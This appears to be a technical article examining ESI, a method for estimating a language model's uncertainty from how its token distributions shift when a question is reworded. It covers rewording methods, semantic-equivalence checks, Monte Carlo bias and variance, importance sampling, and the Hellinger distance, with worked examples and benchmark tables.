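Both methods change only the question. Li and colleagues do not change the instructions, such as the request to answer in one or a few words, so that the model keeps following them. That request also makes replies that start with "Yes" less likely.

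In CoQA, the model answers questions from a supplied passage. Skip-One-Char deletes letters from both the passage and the question. Paraphrasing changes only the final question, because paraphrasing a long document takes time and is likely to lose some of its meaning. The two versions of ESI test different things on CoQA, because only Skip-One-Char can put a typo in the sentence that contains the answer.

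### Checking that the meaning survives

Li and colleagues used two automatic judges to check five rewordings of every question in four datasets (all but CoQA). The first judge is a natural language inference model, which decides whether one text follows from another. The second is Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, which is given both questions and answers yes or no to whether they are equivalent.

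They also ran three other kinds of change through the same checks. The first uses a weak paraphraser, Llama 3 8B, with the same prompt as DeepSeek-V2.5. The second, the typo method, works like Skip-One-Char but replaces the chosen letter with another. The third is the antonym swaps described earlier, which are meant to fail the checks. The table gives the share of rewordings that each judge accepted.

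| Type of change | Inference model | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-One-Char | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| Paraphrase by DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.916 | 0.990 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.717 | 0.980 |
| Typo | 0.967 | 0.932 |
| Antonym | 0.518 | 0.440 |

Letter deletions pass both checks almost every time. The judges' verdicts differ on paraphrases, most of all on those from the weaker model. The inference model rejects 28% of these, while Llama 3 70B rejects only 2%. The inference model also rates typos well above the weaker model's paraphrases, while Llama 3 70B rates them below.

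Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the inference model, which they suspect relies on spurious correlations that make it unstable under paraphrasing. ESI is supposed to detect this same fault in the models it tests. They still think the weaker paraphraser loses a little meaning.

The language-model judge may instead be too lenient. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested four such judges on 80 short passages, each with one planted change of meaning, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". One version of each passage left the rest of the text unchanged. In the other, a language model reworded everything except the altered sentence. The judges should have rejected both versions, but each approved the reworded one more often, by 23 to 60 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the surrounding text was unchanged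 and 60 of 77 when it was reworded. It approved one passage while noting a "minor" shift from "often" to "always".

A judge may therefore miss a change of meaning when many harmless changes surround it. That would favour paraphrases over typos, which fits the scores from Llama 3 70B. The evidence is indirect because Kaliutau used passages of 47 to 262 words, and a change is probably easier to spot in a single question. In a review of 24 of the rewrites, 20 showed a possible further shift in meaning, so the effect isn't due to phrasing alone.

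Wrongful approvals fell by 24 to 76 points when Kaliutau made a simple change to the prompt, telling the judges to check details such as certainty, frequency and scope. The test included no valid full paraphrases, so it is unclear how many good ones the stricter prompt would reject. Li and colleagues asked only whether the two questions were equivalent.

The judges' estimates differ enough to matter in practice. If 99% of DeepSeek-V2.5's paraphrases keep the meaning and failures are independent, about 5% of questions have at least one bad paraphrase among their five. At 91.6%, the share rises to about 36%. Each bad paraphrase is one of the five terms in ESI's average, and it can produce a large shift even when the model reliably answers the original question correctly. Human ratings of a sample would help show which judge is more accurate, but Li and colleagues report none.

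The antonym scores are also surprisingly high. Some swaps may leave the meaning intact, and some questions may contain no word with an antonym, but an acceptance rate of around one half still seems too high for two strict judges.

### Changing enough but not too much

A rewording needs to change enough to disrupt a model's reliance on surface patterns without becoming a different question. ESI failed with antonyms because they changed the meaning too much. Among changes that mostly keep the meaning, stronger ones tend to work better. Averaged over four models, paraphrasing gave an AUROC 0.2 to 1.4 points (out of 100) higher than Skip-One-Char, depending on the dataset, even with half as many rewordings.

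Li and colleagues explain that a paraphrase is a stronger change than a missing letter because it disturbs the structure of the sentence. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found the same pattern with a different kind of score, which measures how much sampled answers vary. They compared paraphrasing with two milder changes: adding irrelevant tokens to the question and varying the system message (the general instructions that precede a conversation). With GPT-3.5, paraphrasing improved error prediction the most.

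Replacing DeepSeek-V2.5 with the weaker paraphraser lowered ESI's AUROC slightly, which Li and colleagues attribute to lost meaning. The drop is small, given that the inference model rejects 28% of the weaker paraphraser's output. Either the inference model wrongly rejects many good paraphrases, or ESI still works when a fair number of paraphrases are bad.

For Skip-One-Char, the probability $p$ controls the strength of the change. At $p = 1$ every word of the Babe Ruth question loses a letter, which might give "Fo whch tem di Bab Rut blas hi lat Majr Leage hom ru?" Raising $p$ made ESI considerably worse at predicting errors in most settings. More deletions helped only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

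Li and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that the link between a question and a popular misconception may itself be causal, and that a model can learn it from its training data as it would learn a fact. A mild rewording would then leave the misconception in place, and changing the answer would take a stronger one. If they are right, this is a problem for the theory behind ESI, because a false belief can survive rewording as well as a true one. Heavier deletion would then help only by damaging the question, so it would no longer keep the meaning.

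The kind of rewording matters as well as the amount. Kostić and colleagues reworded the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, in two ways and gave them to 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, while changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, lowered it by 1.64. They conclude that models depend more on particular words than on sentence structure.

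Their own example suggests another reason for part of the gap. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonym version changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", despite an instruction in the prompt to keep technical terms the same. "Hierarchy of needs" is the established name of Maslow's theory, so a model that is less certain of the new option may be responding to a loss of information.

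In *AgentDiff*'s (2026) tests of language-model agents, paraphrases and synonym swaps led to inconsistent results more often than reordering and formatting changes did, by 18.9 percentage points. Paraphrases change far more characters than formatting does, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was 19.7 points among variants with a similar amount of editing.

### A test of stability and responsiveness

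The shift in a model's probabilities after a rewording would be a poor measure of its uncertainty about any particular question if harmless rewordings always caused large shifts. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, measured these shifts in simulated cases where the correct probabilities are known. Each prompt contained some evidence and a question about which of three states it indicated. Dixon compared the probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL divergence that measures how far two distributions lie from their average.

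One experiment ran 24 cases twice on each of two small OpenAI models. Paraphrasing kept the divergence within a preset margin in 93.8% of comparisons for one model and 100% for the other. Placing the evidence before the definitions of the states, instead of after them, reduced these figures to 70.8% and 81.3%. The reordered prompt contained the same information, so preserving the information does not guarantee stable probabilities.

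Dixon also checked that the probabilities changed when they should, since a model that always gave the same reply would pass any stability test. Contradictory evidence moved the estimate in the correct direction in 95.8% and 100% of runs, and removing evidence made the estimates clearly less accurate. The antonym test of ESI is weaker because it didn't check whether the model's replies changed in the right way.

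These results probably understate how much a harmless paraphrase changes ESI's token distributions. Dixon's models chose among three fixed codes, so their replies could not vary in style. Their prompts also contained the evidence, whereas most of ESI's questions require the model to recall a fact.

### Which rewordings to draw

ESI averages over rewordings drawn from some distribution $f_I$, so the score depends on how often each kind of rewording appears. Suppose light rewordings of a question shift the output distribution by 0.1 and heavy ones shift it by 0.4. The expected score is 0.16 if 80% of a paraphraser's rewordings are light, but 0.34 if only 20% are, even though the question and the model are the same.

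No theory determines the right mixture of rewordings. Cox and colleagues assume that every wording of a question is equally likely. One could instead weight wordings by how often people use them, which would measure how much the reply depends on who is asking. Inv-Entropy finds rewordings with a genetic search, the earlier method SPUQ uses a mix of perturbations, and ESI uses whatever its paraphraser or deletion rule produces.

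The derivation of ESI also requires that $f_I$ sometimes return the original question. Skip-One-Char meets this condition, since it returns the Babe Ruth question unchanged in about 1% of draws. Prompting a model to write new versions of the question doesn't guarantee that it will ever return the original.

A stricter condition appears in Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Their method gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. For this guarantee to hold when only the test questions are reworded, they assume that rewording a rewording gives the same distribution as rewording the original:

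$$\mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid x') = \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of rewordings of $x$, and $x'$ is almost any rewording drawn from it. Skip-One-Char violates this condition because it can turn "team" into "tem" but can't turn "tem" back into "team". A paraphrasing model probably violates it too, since its output tends to reuse words from its input.

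A procedure could meet the condition and still be a poor choice for ESI. Giving every wording equal weight meets it, but so does always returning the same standard wording. If the wording is always the same, two random rewordings never differ, so the expected pairwise KL divergence is zero for every model and question.

A cut-off score chosen with one paraphraser may not suit another. Rankings within a dataset are safer if the procedure treats all questions alike, but Skip-One-Char doesn't quite do so. It leaves a five-word question unchanged in 17% of draws when each word has at least three letters, compared with 1% for the 13-word question about Babe Ruth. Each unchanged copy adds a shift of zero to the average, so short questions can score lower regardless of what the model knows.

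## Monte Carlo approximations that make the divergence computable

Given a way to reword the question, Li and colleagues want to compute the expected pairwise KL divergence, which is the average divergence between a model's answer distributions under two randomly drawn wordings. Nobody can compute this exactly for a language model, so they reach a computable score in four steps, and only the last is an ordinary sampling approximation.

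### Why nobody can sum the divergence directly

The KL divergence between two answer distributions is a sum over every possible complete answer, and the model needs a separate forward pass for each prefix, or possible beginning of an answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰ two-token prefixes, so an exact sum over three-token answers takes about 10¹⁰ passes for each wording of a question, or almost four months at a thousand passes per second.

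Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the set of possible answers is infinite when their length is unlimited. Efficient exact algorithms exist for a few very simple kinds of language model, but the three researchers see no reason to expect one for neural networks. Most researchers therefore estimate the divergence by sampling.

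### Monte Carlo estimates, bias and variance

A Monte Carlo estimate replaces an average that is too large to compute with an average over random samples. It suits the KL divergence, which is itself an average of log ratios over answers drawn from the first distribution. One can therefore sample $M$ answers under the first wording, $\tilde{x}_1$, and compute

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(y^{(m)} \mid \tilde{x}_1)}{p(y^{(m)} \mid \tilde{x}_2)}, \qquad y^{(m)} \sim p(y \mid \tilde{x}_1)$$

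In the earlier example, Boston and New York have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the first wording and 0.5 each under the second, and the true KL divergence is 0.19. The estimate from a single sampled answer is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the answer is Boston, and log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, if it is New York. Neither is close to 0.19, and the second is negative, which a KL divergence never is. But the estimate is right on average, because Boston comes up 80% of the time and 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 is 0.19.

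An estimator with this property is unbiased. Bias is the gap between an estimator's average result and the true value, while variance measures how much its results scatter around their average. Doucet's *Statistical Computing & Monte Carlo Methods* gives the general rule that the variance of an average over independent samples is the variance of one sample divided by the number of samples. The standard deviation is therefore divided by the square root of that number. In the example, it is 0.55 for one answer, 0.18 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred.

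Drawing more samples does not reduce bias. If the procedure estimates the wrong quantity, extra samples only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value. This matters for ESI because its first three steps change what is being averaged.

### The exact step

Before approximating anything, Li and colleagues rewrite the divergence in terms of token distributions. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio for a complete answer is a sum of log ratios, one for each position:

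$$\log \frac{p(y \mid \tilde{x}_1)}{p(y \mid \tilde{x}_2)} = \sum_{t} \log \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}_1)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}_2)}$$

The divergence is the average of this sum over answers drawn under the first wording. Take the term for position $t$ and hold the prefix $y_{<t}$ fixed. Averaging over the next token then gives the KL divergence between the two token distributions at that point. What remains is an average over prefixes:

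$$D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid \tilde{x}_1) \,\|\, p(y \mid \tilde{x}_2)\big) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}_1)}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}_1) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}_2)\big)\Big]$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Li and colleagues handle answers of different lengths by padding each one to a fixed maximum length with the end-of-sequence token. After the first such token, the next one has probability 1 under both wordings, so the padding adds nothing to the divergence.

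Suppose again that the first token is "Boston" with probability 0.8 under the first wording and 0.5 under the second, and treat "New York" as a single token with the rest of the probability. After "Boston", the first wording gives "Braves" 0.9 and "Red Sox" 0.1, while the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4. After "New York", both wordings give the same probabilities. The divergence is 0.19 at the first position and 0.23 after "Boston". The first wording leads to "Boston" 80% of the time, so the total is 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.23, or 0.37. Summing over the three complete answers also gives 0.37.

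The identity is standard in reinforcement learning for language models, where a KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model from its starting point. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states it in the same form, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes token-level terms as the common way to estimate the divergence between whole sequences. The chain rule makes part of the calculation easy, because a forward pass under each wording is enough to compute the token-level divergence after one prefix. The average over prefixes still can't be computed exactly.

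### One greedy answer in place of the average over prefixes

Li and colleagues replace that average with a single answer, $y^*$, which they obtain by greedy decoding under the first wording:

$$K(y, \tilde{x}) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_1, \tilde{x}_2}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y^*_{<t}, \tilde{x}_1) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y^*_{<t}, \tilde{x}_2)\big)\right]$$

They call this use of greedy decoding "one-sample Monte Carlo estimation". A real one-sample estimate would draw the answer at random according to the model's probabilities, which would make it unbiased. Greedy decoding never produces prefixes off the greedy path.

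The first position has no error because there is no prefix to choose, but the error can be large from the second position on. Suppose both wordings give "Boston" probability 0.6 and "New York" 0.4 as the first token. After "Boston", their distributions are identical. After "New York", "Yankees" is more likely under one wording and "Giants" under the other, with a divergence of 1 between them. The true divergence is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, but the estimate is zero because the greedy answer starts with "Boston".

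The greedy estimate can also be too high. If the wordings disagree only after "Boston", the true divergence is 0.6 and the greedy estimate is 1. The estimate can therefore hide a real shift or exaggerate it. But if the model's answer distribution is the same under every wording, all the token-level divergences are zero and so is the greedy estimate.

A single random answer would not necessarily be better than the greedy one. When the wordings differ only after "New York", a random answer gives an estimate of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. This estimate is right on average, but its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) is 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the greedy estimate. With two random answers the error falls to 0.12, and it keeps falling as more are added, while the greedy estimate's error does not change. Greedy decoding is a reasonable choice when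 only one answer can be generated because its error can be smaller, although the term "Monte Carlo" wrongly suggests that its estimate is right on average.

There is also a practical case for the greedy substitution. The user sees the greedy answer, and the tests of ESI label that answer as right or wrong. A shift that occurs only after "New York" may matter little to someone who has been told "Boston Braves". On this view, the substitution measures how stable the model's predictions are along the answer it gives. That may predict errors better than the full divergence, but it is a different quantity, and the argument linking the pairwise divergence to epistemic uncertainty doesn't automatically apply to it.

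The difference is probably greatest for open questions. A model asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds might spread its probability over dozens of first tokens. If the greedy choice has a probability of 0.1, 90% of the distribution goes unexamined after the first position. Li and colleagues expect ESI to have the biggest advantage over entropy on open questions like this.

### The original prompt in place of a random rewording

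The expression still averages over two random wordings, and each first wording needs its own greedy answer. Li and colleagues next fix the first wording as the user's original prompt, $x$:

$$K(y, \tilde{x}) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y^*_{<t}, x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y^*_{<t}, \tilde{x})\big)\right]$$

Here $y^*$ is the greedy answer that the model has already given the user for the original prompt. Li and colleagues say the step is mainly practical, since it avoids generating more answers. They again describe it as a one-sample Monte Carlo estimate and justify it by assuming that the rewording procedure returns the original prompt with positive probability.

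That assumption ensures that the original prompt can be drawn, but not that it is typical. A die can land on six, for example, but six is a poor estimate of its average roll, 3.5.

A one-token answer isolates the effect because the greedy substitution then causes no error. Suppose the original prompt gives Boston a probability of 0.9 and New York 0.1. Rewording A gives them 0.8 and 0.2, rewording B 0.5 each, and the procedure returns each of the three wordings a third of the time. The table shows the divergence for every ordered pair.

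| First wording | From the original | From A | From B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.037 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| A (0.8, 0.2) | 0.044 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.079 |
| B (0.5, 0.5) | 0.511 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.245 |

The expected pairwise divergence is the average of all nine entries, about 0.153 nats. Keeping the original prompt as the first wording in every pair leaves only the top row, which averages about 0.135. The two averages are close here by chance. If the user had typed wording A, the top-row average would have been 0.079. With wording B it would have been 0.245, about three times as large, even though the model, the set of wordings and the meaning of the question are the same.

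The substitution would be unbiased if the user's wording were a random draw from the rewording procedure, since the three averages in the table have a mean of 0.153. That assumption might roughly hold for paraphrases, because a user could easily have typed one of them. It fits Skip-One-Char poorly, because that procedure deletes letters from words, so nearly every rewording contains typos while the original has none.

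The pairwise divergence also differs from what ESI computes when the procedure never returns the original, as may happen when a language model writes the paraphrases. If it returned only A and B, half the time each, the pairwise divergence would be 0.104, while the divergence of the original from A and B would average 0.202, almost twice as much. ESI then measures how far the original is from the other wordings, which may be close to each other.

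As with the greedy answer, there is still a reason to prefer this quantity, because the user wants to know about the reply to the question as asked. It therefore makes sense to treat that wording differently from the rest, but doing so loses some of the symmetry that made the pairwise divergence an average over equivalent questions.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

The sum has one term for each token, so long answers tend to get high totals. Li and colleagues therefore divide by the number of tokens, $N$. They follow Malinin and Gales, who use length-normalised "rates" because distributions over longer sequences can have higher entropy.

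Dividing by length replaces the total divergence with an average per token, which doesn't approximate it. Suppose the model answers with the single token "Boston" and the token-level divergence is 0.19. If it instead writes a six-token sentence in which only the word "Boston" is in doubt, the total is still 0.19, but the average is 0.03. The score falls by a factor of six even though the model is no more certain of the team.

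Leaving the total undivided would cause the opposite problem, because small shifts in style would add up over a long reply. Neither choice is right for every answer. Li and colleagues limit the problem by asking for replies of one or a few words, but acknowledge that ESI may do worse on long answers, where many correct but uninformative tokens dilute the signal.

### Averaging over a handful of rewordings

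What remains is an average over one random rewording, and here Li and colleagues use Monte Carlo estimation in the usual sense. They draw $L$ rewordings and compute

$$\frac{1}{L N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y^*_{<t}, x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y^*_{<t}, \tilde{x}_l)\big)$$

This is the KL version of ESI. The final score has the same structure but uses the Hellinger distance instead of the KL divergence, among other changes.

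Estimating the divergence takes little compute because the model generates the answer only once, token by token, under the original prompt. Teacher forcing then feeds the model each reworded question followed by that same answer, and a single forward pass per rewording gives the token distributions at every position. These passes are independent, so they can run in parallel.

In the example with three wordings, one random rewording gives a divergence of 0, 0.037 or 0.368. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.17 with one rewording, 0.07 with five and 0.05 with ten. With thousands of rewordings, the estimate would settle at 0.135, a bias of 0.018 below the pairwise value of 0.153. With five, the noise is about four times as large as this bias. If the user had typed wording B, however, the bias would be 0.09, about the same as the noise from five rewordings.

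These figures assume independent draws. Skip-One-Char meets this assumption because each version of a question gets its own random deletions. Li and colleagues generate paraphrases by asking a model for several distinct ones at once, so those draws are not independent and the variance falls only approximately in proportion to $1/L$.

Li and colleagues report that ESI's results vary little when they repeat their experiments with different rewordings. This is good evidence of low variance, but it can't reveal bias, because every repetition uses the same original prompt and greedy answer.

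Whether the bias does harm depends on how it varies between questions. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. But in the examples above, using the greedy answer changed a true value of 0.4 to 0 and one of 0.6 to 1. A question with a true divergence of 0.4 can therefore score lower than one with a true divergence of 0.1, and adding more rewordings will not correct the order.

Malinin and Gales take a similar shortcut with ensembles. An exact estimate of the pairwise divergence requires sampling outputs from each model separately. To save time, they sample from the ensemble's average prediction instead. They warn that the result will not converge to the true value however many samples one takes, but add that it may still be useful in practice. ESI can be defended the same way, but the case for it then depends more on how well it predicts errors than on the derivation.

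### Estimators that remove the bias

Replacing the greedy answer with several random ones removes the bias that the first substitution introduced. The simplest way to do this is the plain Monte Carlo estimate described earlier, which compares the probabilities of complete sampled answers. This estimate has high variance and can be negative.

A popular remedy for the negative values, which Amini and colleagues trace to a proposal by John Schulman in 2020, adds a correction with a known average of zero. For an answer with probability $p$ under the first distribution and $q$ under the second, the estimate becomes

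$$\log\frac{p}{q} + \frac{q}{p} - 1$$

This is never negative. But $q/p$ can be enormous for an answer that is very unlikely under the first distribution and not under the second, and one such answer can badly distort the average.

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, based on a technique called Rao–Blackwellisation. The idea is to replace a random quantity with its average whenever part of that average can be worked out exactly, which never increases the variance. The plain estimate uses the log ratio of whichever token the model happened to sample at each position. Their estimator uses the average over every token that the model might have sampled there, which is the exact KL divergence between the two token distributions:

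$$\hat{D}_{RB} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y^{(m)}_{<t}, \tilde{x}_1) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y^{(m)}_{<t}, \tilde{x}_2)\big), \qquad y^{(m)} \sim p(y \mid \tilde{x}_1)$$

The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is unbiased, and it cannot be negative because every term is a KL divergence. In the "Boston Braves" example, the true divergence is 0.37. A plain estimate from one sampled answer is either 0.88 or −0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 0.42 if the first token is "Boston" and 0.19 if it is "New York", with a standard deviation of 0.09. The remaining noise comes entirely from the random sampling of the prefix.

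Amini and colleagues found a smaller gain in their experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated its divergence from the original model, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. The average divergence was 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain estimate and 0.11 for theirs, roughly the improvement from doubling the number of samples. Schulman's version is unbiased in theory but averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to numerical instability.

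The extra precision takes little extra computation, because the forward passes already produce the full token distributions. Storing them is easy for an answer of a few words, but storage can be a constraint when there are very many tokens, as in reinforcement learning. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) lists options for the token-level term that need less storage, such as recording only a few randomly drawn tokens or only the $K$ most probable ones.

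Malinin and Gales had already averaged exact token-level divergences along sampled outputs to estimate reverse mutual information in ensembles. They noted that using whole token distributions may make the estimate more stable when there are few samples.

ESI has almost the same form as this estimator. It also adds up exact token-level divergences along an answer, but it uses a greedy answer. To remove the bias from both substitutions, one would draw two wordings at random, sample an answer under the first, add up the token-level divergences from the second along that answer, and repeat. If the sums are not divided by length, their average is an unbiased estimate of the expected pairwise divergence.

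The unbiased version needs a new generated answer for every pair of wordings, whereas ESI needs only one per question, however many rewordings it uses. Sampling one answer under each of $L$ wordings and checking it against all the other wordings reduces the number of generated answers to $L$, with $L(L-1)$ further passes. With five wordings, that is five answers and 20 passes, compared with one answer and five passes for ESI.

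Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use a design of this kind to measure how sensitive a model is to its prompts. They generate a response to each of $N$ equivalent prompts and average over all pairs:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\big|\log p(y_j \mid x_i) - \log p(y_j \mid x_j)\big|}{T_j}$$

Here $y_j$ is the response to prompt $x_j$ and $T_j$ is its length in tokens. No prompt has a special role, so the result doesn't depend on which one the user typed. Even without the division by length, the index is not an estimate of the KL divergence, because the absolute value stops positive and negative log ratios from cancelling. For the distributions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), the average absolute log ratio over answers drawn from the first is 0.56, almost three times the divergence of 0.19.

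### Correcting for a changed sampler

Sampling from the wrong distribution does not always cause bias, provided that one knows the probabilities involved. Suppose the aim is an average over answers from a distribution $p$, but the samples come from another distribution $q$. Importance sampling multiplies each sample's value by the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Answers that come up too often under $q$ then count for less, and answers that come up too rarely count for more.

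Suppose the wordings differ only after "New York", which has a probability of 0.4, and we sample the two first tokens equally often instead of according to their probabilities. The unweighted average is 0.5, which is too high. Weighting "Boston" by 0.6/0.5 and "New York" by 0.4/0.5 corrects it to 0.5 × 1.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) uses such weights because it deliberately changes the sampler. Ordinary sampling often yields many answers with the same meaning, which wastes computation. The modified sampler uses a natural language inference model to lower the probability of tokens that lead towards answers already in the set. The resulting set is more varied than the language model's output distribution, so its entropy would be misleading without a correction. The method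 weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the altered one, then scales the weights to sum to one. This scaling introduces a small bias, which disappears as the number of samples grows.

Uneven weights make a sample less informative, since a few answers can dominate the total. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. Park and Cho found that it stayed above 0.4 times the actual number, so the 16 answers they drew per question in their main tests were as informative as at least six equally weighted ones.

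Reweighting cannot correct for greedy decoding, because it works only if the sampler can produce every answer that matters, and greedy decoding produces only one. In the example, the "New York" branch never appears, so there is no sample of it to weight more heavily.

Keeping several likely answers helps. Beam search is a decoding method that tracks a fixed number of the most probable partial answers, and Malinin and Gales treat it as a form of importance sampling that weights each answer in proportion to its probability. A beam that keeps both "Boston" and "New York", with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, gives the correct value of 0.4. Greedy decoding is beam search with a single answer, which gets all the weight even if its probability is only 0.1.

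With importance weights, one could also avoid generating new answers for every wording. Amini and colleagues use them to estimate a model's current divergence with samples from an older version of the model. For rewordings, one could sample several answers to the original prompt and reuse them for each pair, weighting every answer by $p(y \mid \tilde{x}_1)/p(y \mid x)$. Teacher forcing gives both probabilities. Nobody appears to have tried this with ESI, but it would reduce the bias of both substitutions and require a few extra answers per question.

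The importance weights can make the estimate unreliable. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance. In the three-wording example, the original prompt yields New York one time in ten, while wording B yields it half the time. Each New York answer reused for wording B therefore has a weight of 5, and a small sample may contain no New York answers. An answer's weight is also the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If every token is 1.2 times as probable under the new wording, the weight is 1.7 after three tokens and 38 after twenty, so the method suits short factual replies much better than long ones.

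## The score as it is computed

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues use a version of ESI that measures the shift in the model's output distributions with the Hellinger distance instead of KL divergence. This final score still keeps the model's answer fixed while the question changes, but it uses only the most probable tokens and gives more weight to tokens where the model was uncertain.

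### The algorithm

For a prompt $x$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Generate the greedy answer $y^*$ to the original prompt and keep the token distribution at each of its $N$ positions.
2. Make $L$ rewordings of the question, ten by deleting letters or five by paraphrasing.
3. Append the same answer $y^*$ to each reworded prompt.
4. Run the model once on each of these texts and record its token distribution at every position of the answer.
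5. Cut every distribution down to its 100 most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one.
6. At each position, compute the Hellinger distance between the distributions under the rewording and under the original prompt.
7. Multiply each distance by the entropy of the original distribution at that position.
8. Average the results over all positions and rewordings.

As a formula, the score is

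$$U_{ESI} = \frac{1}{L N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \alpha_t \, D_H\Big(\tilde{p}^{\,k}(\cdot \mid y^*_{<t}, \tilde{x}_l),\ \tilde{p}^{\,k}(\cdot \mid y^*_{<t}, x)\Big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_l$ is the $l$-th rewording, $y^*_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and $\tilde{p}^{\,k}$ is the token distribution truncated to the top $k = 100$ tokens. $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance. The weight $\alpha_t$ is the entropy of $\tilde{p}^{\,k}(\cdot \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$, so it depends only on the original prompt.

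The fourth step uses teacher forcing. When a model generates text, it must choose each token before it can compute the distribution for the next, so an answer of $N$ tokens takes $N$ passes in sequence. When the answer is already known, the model can process the whole text in one pass, because its distribution at each position depends only on the tokens before it. If the text is a reworded question followed by "Boston Braves", one pass gives the distribution for the first token given the question, the second token given the question and "Boston", and the token after "Braves" given the question and the full answer.

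The model might have answered "New York Yankees" to this rewording. Teacher forcing would still show that difference, but mostly at the first position, because "Braves" is a likely continuation of "Boston" however the question is worded. The comparison also detects shifts too small to change the greedy answer, such as a fall in the probability of "Boston" from 0.9 to 0.6.

### Hellinger distance in place of KL divergence

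The Hellinger distance between two distributions is

$$D_H(p, q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no token has a positive probability under both. Li and colleagues prefer it to KL divergence, which is not symmetric, has no upper limit and violates the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly between two points is never longer than going through a third. The triangle inequality can't matter much here, since ESI only compares a rewording with the original prompt.

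Because the Hellinger distance has an upper limit, a single near-zero probability can't dominate the average. In the earlier example, as the near-zero probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the KL divergence rises from 2.8 to 6.2, while the Hellinger distance rises only from 0.52 to 0.54.

The square root also affects moderate shifts. In the earlier example with three wordings, Boston has a probability of 0.9 under the original prompt, 0.8 under rewording A and 0.5 under rewording B, and New York has the rest. The KL divergences from the original are 0.037 for A and 0.368 for B, so B counts ten times as much as A. The Hellinger distances are 0.100 and 0.325, so B counts only about three times as much. A single paraphrase that changes the meaning of the question therefore distorts the score less than it would with KL divergence.

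Li and colleagues used paraphrases to compare four measures of the shift and averaged the results over four models. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100, with SAR included for comparison. SciQ contains science exam questions, and AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions with several acceptable answers.

| Measure of the shift | SciQ | TriviaQA | CoQA | AmbigQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
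| Hellinger distance | 75.02 | 83.30 | 76.81 | 76.41 | 69.37 |
| KL divergence | 73.43 | 82.13 | 76.68 | 75.66 | 67.81 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 74.15 | 82.76 | 77.02 | 76.62 | 68.81 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 72.85 | 82.20 | 76.17 | 76.39 | 67.86 |
| SAR | 73.47 | 81.27 | 73.38 | 72.82 | 65.65 |

ESI scores higher with Hellinger distance than with KL divergence on all five datasets, by 1.0 point on average. With Hellinger distance, ESI leads SAR by an average of 2.9 points, so about a third of its advantage in this comparison comes from the choice of distance. Li and colleagues write that the other measures still outperform SAR, but on SciQ, KL divergence scores slightly lower than SAR and Bhattacharyya distance scores 0.6 points lower.

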